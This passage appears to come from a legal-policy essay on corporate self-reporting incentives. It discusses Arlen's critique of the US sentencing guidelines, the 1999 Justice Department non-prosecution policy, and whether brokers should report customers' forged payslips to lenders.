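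Arlen argues that the American sentencing guidelines offer companies too little, particularly when managers of large firms are involved and prosecutors most need the company's help. One study found that crimes at publicly traded companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This is consistent with her view but could have other explanations. The Justice Department went further in 1999 by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that police themselves well. Arlen and Kahan write in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution* that companies that meet these policing duties generally avoid conviction and pay less. Under such a policy, a broker that discovered its employee's forgeries in Variant D would have good reason to come forward if it trusted prosecutors to follow the policy.

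Reporting a customer's forgery is different, because the broker is not confessing to its own employee's crime. The danger is closer to the one Takáts describes for banks, so any credit should go to brokers that review their flags before reporting them. A lender that confirms a forgery can also tell the broker which customer account supplied it, much as the music companies sent notices to Cox. The broker then knows about that account whether or not it wanted to, and it would risk liability by sending the same payslips to another lender, even under a rule limited to actual knowledge. Such notices cost the broker almost nothing, but they come too late for the first lender, and a forger can open a new account.
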